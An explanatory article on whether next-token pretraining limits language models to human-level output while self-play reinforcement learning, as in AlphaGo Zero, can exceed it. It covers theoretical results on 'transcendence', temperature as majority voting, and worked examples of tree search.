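# Why self-play reinforcement learning could exceed human level while next-token pretraining tends toward human-like output

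## The two ways of training and the claim about human level

Next-token prediction and self-play reinforcement learning are two ways of training a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable values called parameters. In next-token prediction, the network learns to continue existing text, most of it written by humans. This method is the foundation of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In self-play, the network learns by acting, usually in a game, against a copy of itself. The best-known product of self-play is AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in 2017. It learned the board game Go from the rules alone and became far stronger than any human player. Many researchers have argued that because language models learn from what people wrote, their abilities should level off somewhere near human ability, whereas this limit would not apply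 to a system that learns from its own games.

### Learning from a record

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the words "So long and thanks for", after which the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write text, the program draws one token from these probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again. If it draws "all", the most likely next token is "the", with a probability of 0.77.

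Training runs on the same predictions, except that the answer is already there. The text continues with "all", and the penalty, the cross-entropy loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. With natural logarithms, 0.44 costs about 0.82. Had the writer put "that" instead, the model's 0.08 would have cost 2.53, and complete confidence in the right token would have cost nothing. Over a passage of T tokens the loss is the average:

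L = −(1/T) · Σ log p(next token | all the tokens before it)

The training program then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers L. It moves on to the next position, using the true text as context regardless of what the model predicted. Developers can train on trillions of tokens because the next word serves as the label, so nobody has to add labels. They call this first, broad stage pretraining and the resulting model a base model.

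A model learns a good deal this way. It needs some arithmetic to predict the token after "The square root of 4 is", and some literary history to finish a sentence about who wrote *A Room of One's Own*. But the formula has no term for truth, so when a document contains a wrong sum, the model is trained to predict the wrong digit.

### Learning from results

Reinforcement learning (RL) starts from a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in a situation. In Go, two players take turns placing stones, and the one who controls more of the board at the end wins. Given a position, AlphaGo Zero's network outputs its policy (a probability for each move) and an estimate of who will win. The program plays both sides. The rules determine the winner, and the reward is +1 for the winning side and −1 for the losing side. Training adjusts the network towards stronger play, relying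 largely on a look-ahead search to find better moves, and the adjusted network plays the next batch of games.

In the first games, the moves are random. Since the opponent is a copy of the player, both improve at about the same pace, and so do the games. Silver and Hassabis (2017) described the program as its own teacher in *AlphaGo Zero*, DeepMind's announcement for a general audience.

Researchers measure the strength of such programs on the Elo scale, which rates players by who beats whom. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) rated AlphaGo Zero on a version of the scale in which a player 200 points above an opponent has a 75% chance of winning. The scale has no upper limit and no mark for human level, because the best human is rated like any other player.

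RL also works on language models, and there it looks surprisingly similar to pretraining. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, describe it as guess-and-check. The model writes one or more attempts at a problem, a reward function scores them, usually for correctness, and training continues on those attempts with the ordinary next-token loss, weighted by the reward r. In its simplest form:

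L = −r · log p(attempt | problem)

Replacing the attempt with a human document and setting r to 1 every time turns this back into pretraining. The two methods therefore differ formally only in who produced the text and whether anything checked it. These differences can change what a network learns, because next-token prediction scores agreement with a record while RL scores results. Suppose that in some Go position experts always play move A, but move B wins more often. Training on expert games penalizes the network for any probability it puts on B, however good B is. Self-play rewards B even if no person has ever played it, provided that the policy sometimes tries it.

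### The claim about a human ceiling

In 2017, Silver and colleagues wrote cautiously that even reliable expert data "may impose a ceiling on the performance of systems trained in this manner". They added that RL systems learn from their own experience, which "in principle" lets them exceed human capabilities. In the announcement, Silver and Hassabis made the bolder claim that the program was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge".

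Eight years later, Silver extended the argument from Go to AI in general with Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner who had supervised his doctorate, according to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*. Silver and Sutton (2025) wrote in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that imitating humans is enough to reproduce many human abilities to a competent level, but that imitation alone "has not and likely cannot" take a system past human intelligence in many important areas. They give several reasons. One is that developers have used up, or soon will, most of the human data good enough to improve a strong system. Another is that human writing doesn't contain theorems that nobody has proved yet. A third is that a model inherits the mistakes of its sources. A system that learned to reason from the people of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem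 by spirits, and people moved past such explanations by experimenting, not by rereading the same texts.

Silver and Sutton think, however, that only some forms of RL can exceed human level. Chatbot developers often take the reward from human raters, who judge an answer before anyone has acted on it. A model trained this way cannot find a strategy better than the raters can recognise, a limit Silver and Sutton call an "impenetrable ceiling". They propose using grounded rewards, which measure consequences, and they count human feedback as grounded if it depends on what actually happened. For example, an expert who approves a cake recipe after reading it is giving a prejudgement, while someone who eats the cake and reports how it tasted is giving a grounded reward.

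The essay is a position piece, and its evidence is a list of successes. Most are in games and other simulated tasks with a precisely defined reward (backgammon, Go, chess, poker, StarCraft II), and Silver and Sutton concede that systems of this type never managed the move to open-ended problems. Their main example from mathematics is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more through RL, with a proof checker to test them. AlphaProof is good evidence for adding RL to human data, but weaker evidence about how far human data alone could go, since nobody ran that comparison at the same scale.

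The philosopher Toby Ord applied the idea to learning curves in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). He wrote that RL on a narrow task goes through the human range "without even a kink in the learning curve", as it did in Go and in Atari video games. A model that learns from human text should improve quickly towards the human range, then slow down near the top of it, when there are no better techniques left to copy. Ord compared this to a poor country that grows fast by adopting other countries' technology, and more slowly once it has to invent its own.

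Ord accepts that language models surpass people at certain tasks, and he expects "at least a slow-down" but does not predict a complete stop. He also thinks reinforcement learning gains depth but loses breadth. When DeepMind trained a system on one Atari game, this usually interfered with learning another, and its superhuman Go player could not have played tic-tac-toe. Pretraining, by contrast, covers every subject that people have written about.

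The prediction is useful because it is testable, but testing it is harder than it seems. A test score has to flatten as it nears 100%, so if the best humans also score near 100%, the curve will flatten around human level even if imitation plays no part. Elo ratings avoid this problem because they have no fixed maximum. A fair test would compare both kinds of training on the same task and the same scale.

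### Which humans?

"Human level" has at least three meanings in these arguments, and a system can be above one and below another.

"Human level" can mean the level of the average person. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, defines human-level artificial general intelligence as roughly the median individual's performance on most cognitive tasks. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education as the baseline. This bar is almost meaningless for Go, since most such adults have never played it.

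"Human level" can mean the level of the best individual at a task. The "Levels of AGI" scale, which *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces, compares systems only with skilled adults. Its upper levels begin at the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles, and the last, "superhuman", requires a system to outperform everyone. The original AlphaGo is at the 99th-percentile level, and AlphaZero, a later self-play program, is at the superhuman level.

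Human level can also mean what people know and can do collectively. Genewein and colleagues use this sense to set their standard for superintelligence: a system must reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years. They limit the experts to the technology of 2010 because better tools make people more capable, so the standard would otherwise keep changing.

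This third meaning complicates a simple version of the ceiling claim. Pretraining text comes from millions of people, and a model that only equalled each specialist in their own field would know far more than any person alive, though no specialist would learn anything new from it about their own subject. Such a model would not be above human level task by task, which is the second meaning, but it would be across all subjects taken together. The claims above also use different standards. Ord writes about the top of the human range on a given skill. Silver and Sutton, when they write of theorems and scientific breakthroughs, mean the limit of what anyone knows, which is a much higher standard.

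*To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025) reports that language models have become much more accurate than people at predicting the next word, partly because they retain far more of what they have read and of the text just before the word being predicted. A base model can therefore be superhuman at the task it was trained on and still write like a person. People who argue for a ceiling don't dispute this. Their claim is about the quality of what the model writes or does, which the cross-entropy loss does not measure.

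### A ceiling is different from slow learning

A ceiling is a limit that remains however much data and computing power a developer adds. Efficiency is how much a model learns from a given amount of computing. A method can have a high ceiling but low efficiency, or the reverse. Ord thinks RL is an example of the first, because it passes human level on narrow tasks, yet on long ones he estimates that it gives the model as little as a millionth of the information that pretraining gives for the same amount of computing. Silver and Sutton write that progress from human data is slowing, but diminishing returns would not by themselves establish a ceiling.

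A model that is learning very slowly looks from outside like one that has stopped. For example, Tsilivis and colleagues trained small language models from scratch to work out whether a string of 50 bits has an odd or even number of 1s. A quarter of the training examples contained a worked solution, one bit at a time, and the rest gave only the answer. After about ten million examples of next-token prediction, the models' most probable responses were still no more accurate than guessing. After a short run of RL from a late enough checkpoint, they were right essentially every time.

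The base model had learned the worked method and used it in about a quarter of its responses when it sampled at random. In the other three quarters, it copied the short format and guessed, so its most probable response was a guess. RL increased the share of worked solutions because they were always right, while guesses were right only half the time. If training keeps only the correct responses, the share of worked solutions rises from 25% to 40% after one round and to 57% after two, and by then the most probable response is a worked one.

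With strings of 11 or 12 bits, next-token prediction eventually learned the task without RL, so the flat line during pretraining was not a permanent limit. Tsilivis and colleagues attribute the failure at 50 bits to a shortage of examples, not to a limit on what the network could represent. RL also did not invent the correct method, which the researchers had put in the training data from the start.

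### Both signals in one model

The two kinds of training do not divide neatly between language models and superhuman systems, and did not even in Go. Silver and colleagues recount that the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015 first learned to predict expert moves and then improved by RL. AlphaGo Zero dropped the step of predicting expert moves.

Current language models follow the older order. Jurafsky and Martin list three stages: pretraining; then instruction tuning, in which the model imitates good responses to requests (with the same cross-entropy loss); then training on preferences or other rewards. For the largest model in the K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026), a recent open model, next-token prediction ran over 15.1 trillion tokens and took most of the computing. The team continued with the same objective on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen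 text. Then they used RL to train separate copies for five areas, including search and scientific reasoning, with a verifier scoring each outcome. They merged the copies into one model and finished with another round of imitation to repair the remaining weaknesses.

The stages can also repeat. DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that made RL for reasoning famous, went through imitation, RL, imitation and RL again, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training. In the second round of imitation, it learned from its own best outputs after RL. OpenAI likewise credits both pretraining and RL for its current generation in *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). We can therefore learn little about either training signal from a finished model's results until someone separates the stages.

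The record is also changing. About 10 trillion of the pretraining tokens that the K2 Team prepared are synthetic, meaning that software generated them. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text, including human writing and synthetic data from the company's earlier models GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, which had themselves been trained with RL. If imitation does hold a model to the level of its sources, the sources for a model like this one now include earlier models as well as people.

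## Theory: does predicting human behaviour limit a model to human ability?

The usual informal argument for a human ceiling is that a model that learns to copy people cannot be better than the people it copies. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved one version of this in *Transcendence*. The proof is short and correct, but it relies on assumptions that real language models violate, and some of these violations let a model outperform everyone who supplied its data.

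### The proof

Take k sources, for instance chess players. Given an input x (a position), source i gives the output y (a move) with probability f_i(y | x). To build the training record, someone shows each input to one source, picked at random with equal chances, and writes down the answer. Over many examples the record follows the average of the sources:

f̄(y | x) = (1/k) · Σ f_i(y | x)

The model with the lowest possible cross-entropy loss on this record gives exactly these average probabilities. Suppose that in a certain position 70% of the recorded moves are a blunder and 30% are the good move. If the model gives the blunder a probability of q, its average loss is:

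−0.7 · log q − 0.3 · log(1 − q)

The loss is 0.69 at q = 0.5 and 0.76 at q = 0.9, and it is lowest, at 0.61, when q = 0.7, the true frequency. With any number of moves, the loss is still lowest at the true frequencies, because it is the sum of the record's entropy and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the record and the model. The entropy measures how unpredictable the moves are, and the model cannot change it. The divergence measures how far the model is from the record, and it is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise.

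Now give every move a reward r(x, y) for how good it is. The average reward of a player, or of a model, is the sum of each move's reward times its probability, so averaging the probabilities also averages the rewards. Writing R for the average reward over a set of test positions:

R(model) = (1/k) · Σ R(f_i) ≤ the highest R(f_i)

This is Proposition 1 of Zhang and colleagues. It rules out what they call "transcendence" in this setting, meaning that the model cannot score higher than every one of its sources. Taken literally, it sets a lower limit than the usual claim about a human ceiling. If three players score 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the model scores 0.5, well below the best of them. It equals the best source only when all the sources are equally good.

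The same result holds for outputs longer than one token. A model that perfectly predicts each token from the tokens before it also reproduces the sources' distribution over whole essays or solutions, so its essays and solutions have the same average score as the sources'.

### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes that every source answers the same inputs equally often, so no source specialises in a subject. It also assumes unlimited data and a model that can represent any function, which is why the model matches the average exactly. Training must cover the test inputs, and the model must sample its outputs from its own probabilities, at a temperature of 1.

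Zhang and colleagues describe their setting as simplified, and none of these conditions holds exactly for a language model. The effect of limited data is the hardest to predict, because a model that fails to match the average player could be either worse or better. Usually it will be worse, but a model that learned the regular patterns in people's play without their slips would be better. A commenter on Cleo Nardo's post *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* suggests something similar. Language models and people have different inductive biases (tendencies to favour one pattern over another when the data fit both), so a model might not learn human habits that come only from the way human minds work. That is a conjecture, but the consequences of relaxing the other assumptions can be worked out.

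### Low temperature works like a vote

Temperature is the easiest assumption to break, since it is only a setting that the user chooses when running the model. In the usual form, a temperature of τ changes the model's probabilities like this:

p_τ(y) = p(y)^(1/τ) / Σ p(y′)^(1/τ)

At τ = 1 nothing changes. As τ falls towards zero, all the probability moves to whichever option was the most probable. (Zhang and colleagues write a formula that divides the probabilities themselves by τ, where the usual one divides their logarithms. The values in between differ, but both lead to the same top choice.)

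Suppose three players each find the best move half the time and otherwise make one particular mistake, which is different for each player. The average distribution gives 1/2 to the best move and 1/6 to each mistake. At a temperature of 1, the model scores 0.5, like each of the players. At a temperature of 0.5, the formula squares the probabilities, and the best move's share rises to 0.75. At 0.25 it is 0.96, and at zero the model plays the best move every time and scores 1.

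The best move gets the highest probability, even though nobody told the model it was best, because all three players sometimes play it, while only one player makes each mistake. This is why Zhang and colleagues compare low temperature to a majority vote. A model that had learned from only one player would gain nothing from low temperature, because that player's best move and favourite mistake would be equally likely.

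Their Proposition 2 shows that the model scores higher than the best source at every temperature below some positive threshold if and only if the model's top choice scores higher than that source. This is because the model's score moves smoothly towards its top choice's score as the temperature falls.

Propositions 3 and 4 give two cases in which the top choice is perfect. In Proposition 3, a single source sometimes plays the best move and otherwise picks at random. Suppose the source deliberately plays the best move 10% of the time and otherwise picks at random from all 20 legal moves. The best move then turns up 14.5% of the time and every other move 4.5%, so always taking the top choice gives perfect play even though the source is a very poor player.

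Proposition 4 replaces the careless player with specialists, each of whom is always right on one part of the subject and guesses everywhere else. With ten specialists, 20 possible answers and equal-sized parts, the arithmetic is the same, and the right answer gets 14.5% while each wrong one gets 4.5%. The test has to draw on at least two of the specialities, because otherwise one specialist would already have a perfect score.

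These two results depend heavily on errors being random. When real chess players go wrong, they tend to choose a move that looks good rather than pick uniformly among the legal moves. Changing the temperature also can't make a model play a move it gives zero probability, because zero raised to any positive power is still zero. A model that has learned the record exactly therefore never plays a move that none of its sources play. Zhang and colleagues make a similar point about their own work, writing that the removal of errors "does not offer any evidence" that a model can produce solutions beyond a human expert.

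A model that plays only moves people play can still play a better game than any player it learned from could be expected to. If a game depends on forty decisions like the one above, a player who gets each right half the time will get all forty right less than once in a trillion games. The model at zero temperature gets all forty right every time.

### When the sources share a mistake

Suppose all three players make the same mistake whenever they miss the best move. If they still find the best move half the time, the mistake also has a probability of one half, and the vote is a tie. The vote does harm only if the shared mistake is more common than the best move. The table gives the model's score in four cases.

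| What each player does | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Top choice only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best move 50%, otherwise a different mistake each | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Best move 50%, otherwise the same mistake | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Best move 40%, otherwise a different mistake each | 0.40 | 0.57 | 1 |
| Best move 40%, otherwise the same mistake | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0 |

In the last two rows, the three players are equally good, and each plays a particular mistake more often than the best move. Voting turns them into a model that is always right if their mistakes differ, but always wrong if they share the same mistake. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves more generally that, in a vote over many samples, the right answer beats a wrong one if it is more probable and loses to it if it is less probable.

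Low temperature reduces accuracy in the bit-counting experiment of Tsilivis and colleagues. The base model worked out the answer in a quarter of its random samples and guessed in the rest, so those samples should have been right about 62.5% of the time. Its most probable response was a guess, which would be right 50% of the time.

More voters do not necessarily help. The Condorcet jury theorem of 1785 holds that if each voter is right more than half the time and the voters err independently, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. But people who learned from the same teachers and books do not err independently. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), which concerns repeated attempts by one language model at competition mathematics, gives a formula for the loss. With N votes and an average correlation of ρ between their errors, the effective number of votes is:

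N / (1 + (N − 1) · ρ)

Eight votes with a correlation of 0.3 are worth about 2.6 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be worth only 3.3.

*Odds Law* (2026) shows that a majority vote can still be reliable when the voters are correlated. It models voters who have something in common, such as their training, and finds that the majority of a large enough group is right as long as the shared factor never pushes the voters below 50% accuracy. In cases where it does, the majority is wrong no matter how many voters there are. For a language model, this means that more text from the same population will not correct a misconception that most of the population holds.

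*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found this problem in a vote among 15 language models on multiple-choice questions. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority vote scored 0.843, below the best single model's 0.905, even though for 98.4% of the questions at least one model had the right answer. The models shared much of their training text, so these figures do not measure how often human writers share a mistake.

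Voting also helps less when the source's answers become more consistent. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) compared a model's answers with and without written reasoning. With reasoning, the model was wrong less often, but its remaining errors were concentrated on fewer answers, which makes them harder for a vote to remove.

### When the people who know write more

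The proof had every source answering every question equally often. In reality lawyers write more about law than cryptographers do. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, replace the plain average with a weighted one:

f̄(y | x) = Σ g(i | x) · f_i(y | x)

Here g(i | x) is the probability that a text about x came from source i. The model learns what text on a subject looks like without having to identify the experts. If experts wrote most of that text, their answers get most of the weight in the model's predictions.

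Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions correctly and 30% of questions about cryptography, while a cryptographer does the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of both, each scores 60%. If each wrote half the text on each subject, the model would also score 60%, as Proposition 1 requires. But if each wrote 90% of the text on their own subject, the model would answer correctly 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 84% of the time, beating both of them at a temperature of 1 without any voting.

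Theorem 2.1 of Abreu and colleagues states a condition that two sources, a and b, must meet for this to happen. With r_a(x) for the average reward of source a on input x, and E for the average over the test:

E[(r_a(x) − r_b(x)) · (g(a | x) − g(b | x))] > 0

In words, each source must tend to write more on subjects where it is the better of the two. In the example, the product is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 on both subjects. The proof adds together the inequality that must hold for the model to beat a and the one that must hold for it to beat b.

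The condition is necessary but not sufficient. Suppose a is right 90% of the time on every tested subject, b is right 30% of the time, and a writes 90% of the text. The product is again 0.48, but the model scores 0.84, below a's 0.90, because b is less accurate than a on every subject.

The condition can also fail badly. If the lawyer and the cryptographer each wrote 90% of the text on the other's subject, the model would score 0.36, worse than either of them. This is plausible for topics such as nutrition or investing, where many people who know little write a great deal.

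This mechanism can only add breadth. On any single question, the model's accuracy is a weighted average of its sources' accuracies, so it cannot exceed that of the best source. The model's 84% on legal questions therefore stays below the lawyer's 90%. To beat the lawyer on law, the model would need another mechanism, such as the vote.

### Questions that nobody in the record has answered

The remaining assumption is that training covers the test questions. When it does not, there are no answers to average, so the averaging proof does not apply. For example, one source might give the town a composer came from, and another the country that town is in. Neither source gives the composer's country, but a model that has learned both facts might be able to infer it.

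Abreu and colleagues call this skill generalization. They argue that when there are enough facts of this kind, a rule for linking two facts is simpler than a memorised list of every linked pair, so a learner that favours simple solutions should find the rule. Their theory does not guarantee that a real network will find it, so experiments have to test this. They also say that their framework leaves out what they call skill discovery. This is a significant omission here because AlphaGo Zero was claimed to have found knowledge for itself, not just combined what people already knew.

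Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, disputed the claim that next-token prediction cannot surpass people in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He suggested a more ambitious kind of generalization, in which users ask a good enough model what a person with great insight and wisdom would do. Zhang and colleagues mention Decision Transformer, a method with a similar logic. Its training examples include a score for how well each attempt went, and users can then ask for a higher score than any in the data.

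Proposition 1 doesn't rule out a model answering as someone wiser than any of its sources, because a request for such a person falls outside the training data. For the same reason, training doesn't determine what the model should answer. The model could also simply predict what people usually write. When a text on the internet introduces a character as a genius, an author of normal ability usually wrote the character's lines, and an accurate predictor would write similar ones. Whether a model extrapolates to real insight or produces a familiar portrayal of it depends on what it has learned, which the training objective alone doesn't determine.

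### Predicting can be harder than writing

So far "source" has meant a person, but the sources of a text include everything that shaped it. Nardo gives the example of Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human player. If the internet contains many games between copies of Stockfish, a model can lower its loss on those games by learning to play like Stockfish. The moves came from the program, even if people uploaded the games. Nardo doesn't claim that any particular network could learn this, only that human authorship doesn't rule it out. Commenters on the post add stock prices and the results sections of scientific papers, whose contents no author could have predicted without looking. With sources like these, even the strict bound of Proposition 1 no longer limits a model to human level.

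Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, argued more broadly in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting a text can take more intelligence than writing it. He supposes that somewhere on the internet there is a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers and then the two primes, such as "8633, 89, 97". To write that line, a person picks 89 and 97 and multiplies them. The model gets the product first, so to predict the rest it has to find the factors, which is much more work.

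There are 21 two-digit primes, so a model that knew only that one of them came next could not get its loss below about 3.04. If the list always puts the smaller prime first, a model that could factor the number would have a loss near zero. Yudkowsky doesn't expect a GPT to do this with large primes. He uses the example to argue that the objective keeps rewarding improvement after the model has matched the writer's ability.

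He also argues that writers may spend days on a passage that the model has to predict in a fixed number of computing steps per token, and that predicting exactly which mistake someone will make can take more understanding than making it. He compares the model to an actress who plays a character so accurately that she reproduces the character's errors, without being as error-prone herself. He concludes that a GPT's task is harder than being a human, and that it would therefore be surprising if GPTs ended up thinking the way humans do.

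One commenter, in the most detailed reply, agrees that "in the limit the task is of unlimited difficulty" but disputes what Yudkowsky infers from this. Human brains predict their own sensory input, and that task has no upper limit either. Perfectly predicting everything a person sees would require knowing nearly everything about the world, but people do not become all-knowing by attempting it. They also have every incentive to predict winning lottery numbers, and cannot. On this view, the difficulty of a task reveals little about the system attempting it, because the system's abilities depend on its architecture and limited resources.

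The reply makes the same objection to the actress example. Some human errors are systematic, and the way to predict them with the least computation is often to reproduce the faulty reasoning behind them. Other errors are random, and a model would waste capacity trying to predict them. So training a network to predict human mistakes may well make it reason somewhat as people do, including making similar mistakes.

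Yudkowsky answered that he had meant only that being human is not enough to solve the GPT's task, and that he was rebutting people who thought imitation *could not* lead past human ability. The reply he was answering accepts that rebuttal. The remaining disagreement is about how capable real networks become, and the reply seems right that the lack of a cap on the task is no evidence that a given model will reach any particular level. A later reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* considered the question academic by 2024, since developers had started to train on synthetic data and human feedback too. It still matters for working out which part of the training produced a finished model's abilities.

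### A good predictor can still write like a person

Proposition 1 is compatible with Yudkowsky's argument because it is about how good a model's outputs are, while his argument is about how well the model predicts. The ideal model in the proposition predicts its sources as well as any system could, yet its samples only match the sources' average score.

In the earlier position where people blunder 70% of the time, the perfect predictor gives the blunder a probability of 0.7, for a loss of 0.61. If it chooses moves according to its own probabilities, it finds the good move 30% of the time. A far stronger player that gives the good move a probability of 0.99 has a loss of 3.23 on the record of human moves, more than five times as high, and further training on that record would push it towards the blunder. Accurate prediction includes predicting mistakes, so past a certain point a lower loss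 can mean worse play. The fact that some language models beat people at guessing the next word therefore doesn't rule out a ceiling on what models write.

A comment exchange on Yudkowsky's post describes a model that predicts as well as it feasibly can but still produces plainly defective output. The example uses a cryptographic hash function, which turns any text into a string of random-looking characters. Computing the string from the text is easy, but recovering the text from the string is impractical. A person with a computer can easily write a document that gives the string before the sentence that produced it, because they can choose the sentence first and then compute the string.

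A model that predicts from left to right cannot tell what the string will be, so its best policy is to give each of the 16 possible characters a probability of 1/16. When it writes a document, it produces random characters followed by an unrelated sentence. It could in principle choose a sentence first and compute the matching string, but training would remove this behaviour because the sentence would almost never be the one in the training document.

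Conversely, a model could have more ability than its text shows. In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, Scott Alexander warns against inferring how a system thinks from the objective that shaped it. Evolution selected people for reproduction, but someone doing a sum is not thinking about reproduction. Similarly, a network trained to predict text may have learned to do arithmetic because that helps it predict a teacher's next word. A chess model might likewise compute the best move to estimate how often people miss it.

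A network that predicts a human blunder may have worked out the better move, or it may have learned only that people tend to blunder in such positions. The two networks could have the same loss and write the same games, but only the first would have ability beyond what its games show. Even with that network, lowering the temperature would make play in such a position worse, because the blunder is the more common move. The user would need a prompt that calls for stronger play, or further training that rewards the good move.

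## Theory: how self-play can improve without a human teacher

AlphaGo Zero also learns by imitation. Its network trains to predict moves with the same kind of cross-entropy loss as a language model, but the moves come from a search that uses the network and plays better than the network alone. As the network learns to predict the search's moves, the search improves too, because it relies on the network.

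### The AlphaGo Zero loop

The network outputs a policy p and a value v. The policy gives a probability to each of the 361 points on the board and to passing. The value estimates the result for the player whose turn it is, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win.

Before each move, the program runs Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which looks ahead by simulating continuations of the game. It runs 1,600 simulations in about 0.4 seconds. Each one starts from the current position and follows a path through positions that earlier simulations examined, until it reaches a new one. At every step of the path, the program picks the move with the highest score:

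score(a) = Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N_total / (1 + N(a))

Q(a) is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through move a. P(a) is the network's probability for the move, N(a) is the number of simulations that have tried it, and N_total is the number that have tried any move from that position. The constant c sets how much the search explores. The first term favours moves that have led to good positions. The second favours moves that have a high probability under the network but few simulations. Because the second term grows with N_total, the search eventually returns to moves it has rarely tried.

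When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it once, giving a value for the position and a probability for each legal move. If the game is over, the program uses the game's result as the value instead. The program then goes back along the path, adds one to each visit count and includes the new value in each average, reversing its sign on the opponent's turns. It picks the opponent's moves by the same rule, from the opponent's side, so it looks for the strongest replies to its own moves.

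After the last simulation, each move's share of the visits becomes its probability, π(a). A temperature setting adjusts these probabilities as it does in a language model. For the first 30 moves of a training game, the temperature is 1, so the program chooses moves with probability proportional to their visits, which keeps the games varied. After that, it plays the most visited move.

When the game ends, the program stores every position with its search probabilities π and the result z (+1 or −1) for the player to move. Training draws positions at random from the latest 500,000 games and adjusts the parameters θ to lower this loss:

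l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) · log p(a) + k · ‖θ‖²

The first term penalises the network for predicting the wrong winner. If the player to move wins 55% of the games from a certain kind of position, the average result is 0.1, and v = 0.1 gives the lowest average penalty. The second term is the cross-entropy between the search's probabilities and the network's. The third is the sum of the squared parameters times a small constant (0.0001), which discourages the network from memorising individual games.

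After every 1,000 training steps, the new network plays 400 test games against the best network so far, with both using search. If it wins more than 55% of them, it replaces that network and generates the next 25,000 games. An equally strong network would pass by luck about once in fifty tests. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) dropped this test for AlphaZero in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. AlphaZero always plays with its latest parameters and still became superhuman, so the method can work without this safeguard.

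### A worked example

For example, a Go position might have two plausible moves. Move A captures a stone, and the network gives it a probability of 0.8. Move B is a quiet defensive move with a probability of 0.2. Move A is a mistake because the opponent has an unusual reply that kills a large group of stones. But the network gives that reply a low probability.

To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that the first 20 simulations through A examine natural replies and return a value of +0.5 each. Then the search finds the strong reply, and every later simulation through A returns −0.5. Simulations through B always return +0.1. With c = 1, the selection rule gives these visits:

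| Simulations so far | Visits to A | Visits to B | Average value of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 13 | 0 | +0.50 |
| 50 | 37 | 13 | +0.04 |
| 100 | 44 | 56 | −0.05 |
| 1,600 | 86 | 1,514 | −0.27 |

At a temperature of 1, the training target is now 5.4% for A and 94.6% for B. The network's probabilities of 80% and 20% have a cross-entropy of 1.53 on this target, which would fall to 0.21 if the network matched the target exactly. If the true values are −0.5 for A and +0.1 for B, a player who follows the network's probabilities wins 31% of games from here, and one who follows the search's probabilities wins 53%.

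Every value in this search could have come from the same network that ranked A above B. The network was wrong about A, but the dead group is much easier to recognise once the strong reply has been played. The search carries that later evaluation back to the earlier decision. After training, the network immediately ranks B above A in this position and in similar ones, so the next search uses few simulations on A and can look further ahead along B. Near the end of a game, the rules supply the values, and over many rounds of training this information spreads back to earlier positions.

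The final scores of the two moves are almost equal, at 0.100 for A and 0.105 for B. This is no accident. As *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) explains, the search moves towards the policy that makes all the scores equal. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, showed that the share of visits y(a) approximately maximises

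Σ y(a) · Q(a) − λ · KL(P, y)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the network's policy and the new one. The weight λ shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of simulations. A short search therefore stays close to the network's policy, and a long one follows the values it has found.

### Why no human limit appears

Silver and colleagues describe the loop as a form of policy iteration, a classic method that alternates between two steps. Policy evaluation estimates how well the current policy does from each position, and policy improvement uses those estimates to choose better actions. In AlphaGo Zero, the search improves the policy and the results of the games evaluate it. With q(a) for the true value of each move, a step is an improvement if

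Σ π_new(a) · q(a) ≥ Σ π_old(a) · q(a)

In the worked example, the left side is +0.07 and the right side is −0.38.

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, developed a very similar method, Expert Iteration, and tested its parts separately on Hex, a board game where each player tries to connect two opposite sides. They first trained a network to predict the moves of an ordinary tree search that ran 10,000 simulations per move. Playing without any search, the network won 87 of 162 games against that tree search, so imitation had made it about as strong as the search. When they used the network to guide the search, the combination won 97% of its games against the original search. By comparison, the original search with twice as many simulations won only 56% of its games against the original.

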